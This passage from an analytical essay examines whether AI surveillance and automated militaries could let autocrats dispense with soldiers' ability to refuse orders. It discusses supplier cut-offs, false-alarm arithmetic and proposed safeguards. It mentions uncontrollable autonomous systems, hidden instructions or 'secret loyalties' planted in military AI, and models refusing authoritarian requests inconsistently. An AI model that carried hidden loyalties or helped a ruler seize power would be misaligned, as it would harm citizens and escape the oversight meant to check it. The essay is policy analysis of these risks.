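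*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure, because autonomous systems will act in ways that governments can neither control nor punish, and automation will leave more citizens redundant and disaffected. Public disaffection matters less if machines can suppress unrest cheaply, but uncontrollable systems could be a serious danger even for a ruler who trusted every engineer.

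### Suppliers who can refuse

The Insider reports that autocratic governments rely on imported microchips to run AI surveillance and often get them despite restrictions. A foreign supplier or its government can cut off the chips, updates or cloud computing that a system needs. But the supplier may not know what the system has been ordered to do, so it may be less able than soldiers in the street to refuse a particular order.

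The effect of a supplier's refusal depends on its competitors, as a dispute in the United States in early 2026 shows. The AI company Anthropic objected to terms allowing the Defense Department "all lawful use" of its models, because it thought the law still permitted some kinds of mass surveillance. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced its own agreement soon afterwards.

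The case involved a democracy with several capable AI companies at home, and Anthropic could challenge the decision in court. A small dictatorship has fewer suppliers, so losing one could hurt it more. But a ruler with several suppliers can replace one that objects, and a new AI model may be ready within days.

### The people who remain

Most governments will probably automate enforcement gradually, and the people still involved can fail to act. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that surveillance does not guarantee enforcement, because a regime's agents can shirk, defect or disobey. Iran had installed AI cameras to detect women breaking its dress code, but the cameras did not stop millions from protesting in January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded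 30,000.

They also argue that surveillance creates work. Suppose a system is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom threaten the regime. It would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. In a country of 50 million, one scan would produce roughly 500,000 false alarms. If each took an hour to check, a monthly scan would require about 3,000 full-time officers.

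Many secret police forces could manage that burden, and better software could reduce it. At 99.99% accuracy, each scan would produce only 5,000 false alarms. Anastasopoulos and Lian think the problem will persist because people change their behaviour to avoid detection and local officials manipulate the data. These objections are stronger than the arithmetic, since a system tested on last year's dissidents may be much less accurate against this year's.

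Rulers could also use AI to control their remaining soldiers. In an earlier example, a soldier whose real pay had fallen to 30 would stay if the regime had at least a 67% chance of survival, given a penalty of 30 for desertion. If phone tracking and facial recognition doubled the share of deserters the regime caught, the average penalty would double to 60, and the soldier would stay if the regime had at least a 44% chance of survival. A government could therefore get more obedience from unpaid soldiers long before it could replace them, as long as someone was still willing to arrest deserters.

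According to War on the Rocks, China's army newspaper says that AI may sort data and draft options but a human commander must make the final decision. In January 2026 the government announced investigations of two of its most senior generals. A leadership that distrusts its generals has a reason to want machines that obey it directly, but official doctrine has not moved toward them. A human commander is a much weaker safeguard than a human army, though, because one obedient officer in charge of 1,000 machines could do what once required 1,000 people to obey.

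### What rulers would gain and citizens would lose

The old check was never very reliable. In Zaire, unpaid soldiers looted for years before the check helped to remove Mobutu. If machines replaced soldiers who lived by robbery, some civilians would be safer at first.

A ruler who automated the army to avoid paying soldiers would remove both those who protest over wages and those who refuse orders for other reasons, like the Syrian deserters who objected to killing civilians. Refusals of the second kind often did more to protect the public than wage protests did.

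### What would settle the question

Researchers could begin by looking at governments that miss several months of security wages after buying surveillance systems or armed robots. The case for automation would be stronger if:

- police and soldiers left in large numbers and the government still kept control of its cities;
- armed machines suppressed a mutiny or mass protest with only a handful of operators;
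- rulers with more automation stopped protecting their guards' pay during a crisis;
- police forces shrank for years without losing their ability to make arrests.

The sceptics would have a stronger case if a supplier disabled a ruler's machines by withholding parts or updates, or if a small group of technicians won large concessions by stopping work. Their case would also be stronger if rulers with extensive surveillance kept paying their guards first, which would suggest that they did not trust the machines to protect them. A regime that survived with both AI and a well-paid army would be poor evidence for either side.

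### Proposed safeguards

Davidson and co-authors recommend that governments set rules for military AI before it becomes powerful enough to help someone seize power. They say no single person should be able to command enough of it for a coup. Orders could pass through several officers or require approval from several senior officials, and judges might be able to veto them. Governments should also buy military AI from more than one developer, so that one company's hidden instructions could not control the whole force, and independent auditors should search the systems for secret loyalties.

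Another proposal is to train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to take part in a coup. Such systems would have some of the human ability to refuse but would not need wages. But it is unclear how they should act when a president and a parliament each accuse the other of breaking the law. An established dictator can also change the law. Current models do not refuse reliably either. *The Dictatorship Eval*, a test of leading AI models, found that some refused openly authoritarian requests but refused inconsistently when the purpose was less obvious.

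OpenAI's agreement with the Defense Department bars domestic mass surveillance and requires human responsibility for the use of force, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). Some legal experts quoted by The Decoder doubt that such commitments mean much without explicit exceptions in the contract. A requirement for human responsibility would preserve much more of the old check if it kept many people in a position to refuse than if one official could approve thousands of attacks at once.

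Davidson and co-authors wrote their safeguards mainly for democracies, and accept that a powerful leader could remove many of them. Existing autocrats have little reason to adopt rules that limit their control. They may still buy from several suppliers to protect themselves from a coup, while making sure that all the machines obey them. Foreign governments could restrict what their companies sell to such rulers, but this would work only if other exporters did not supply them instead.
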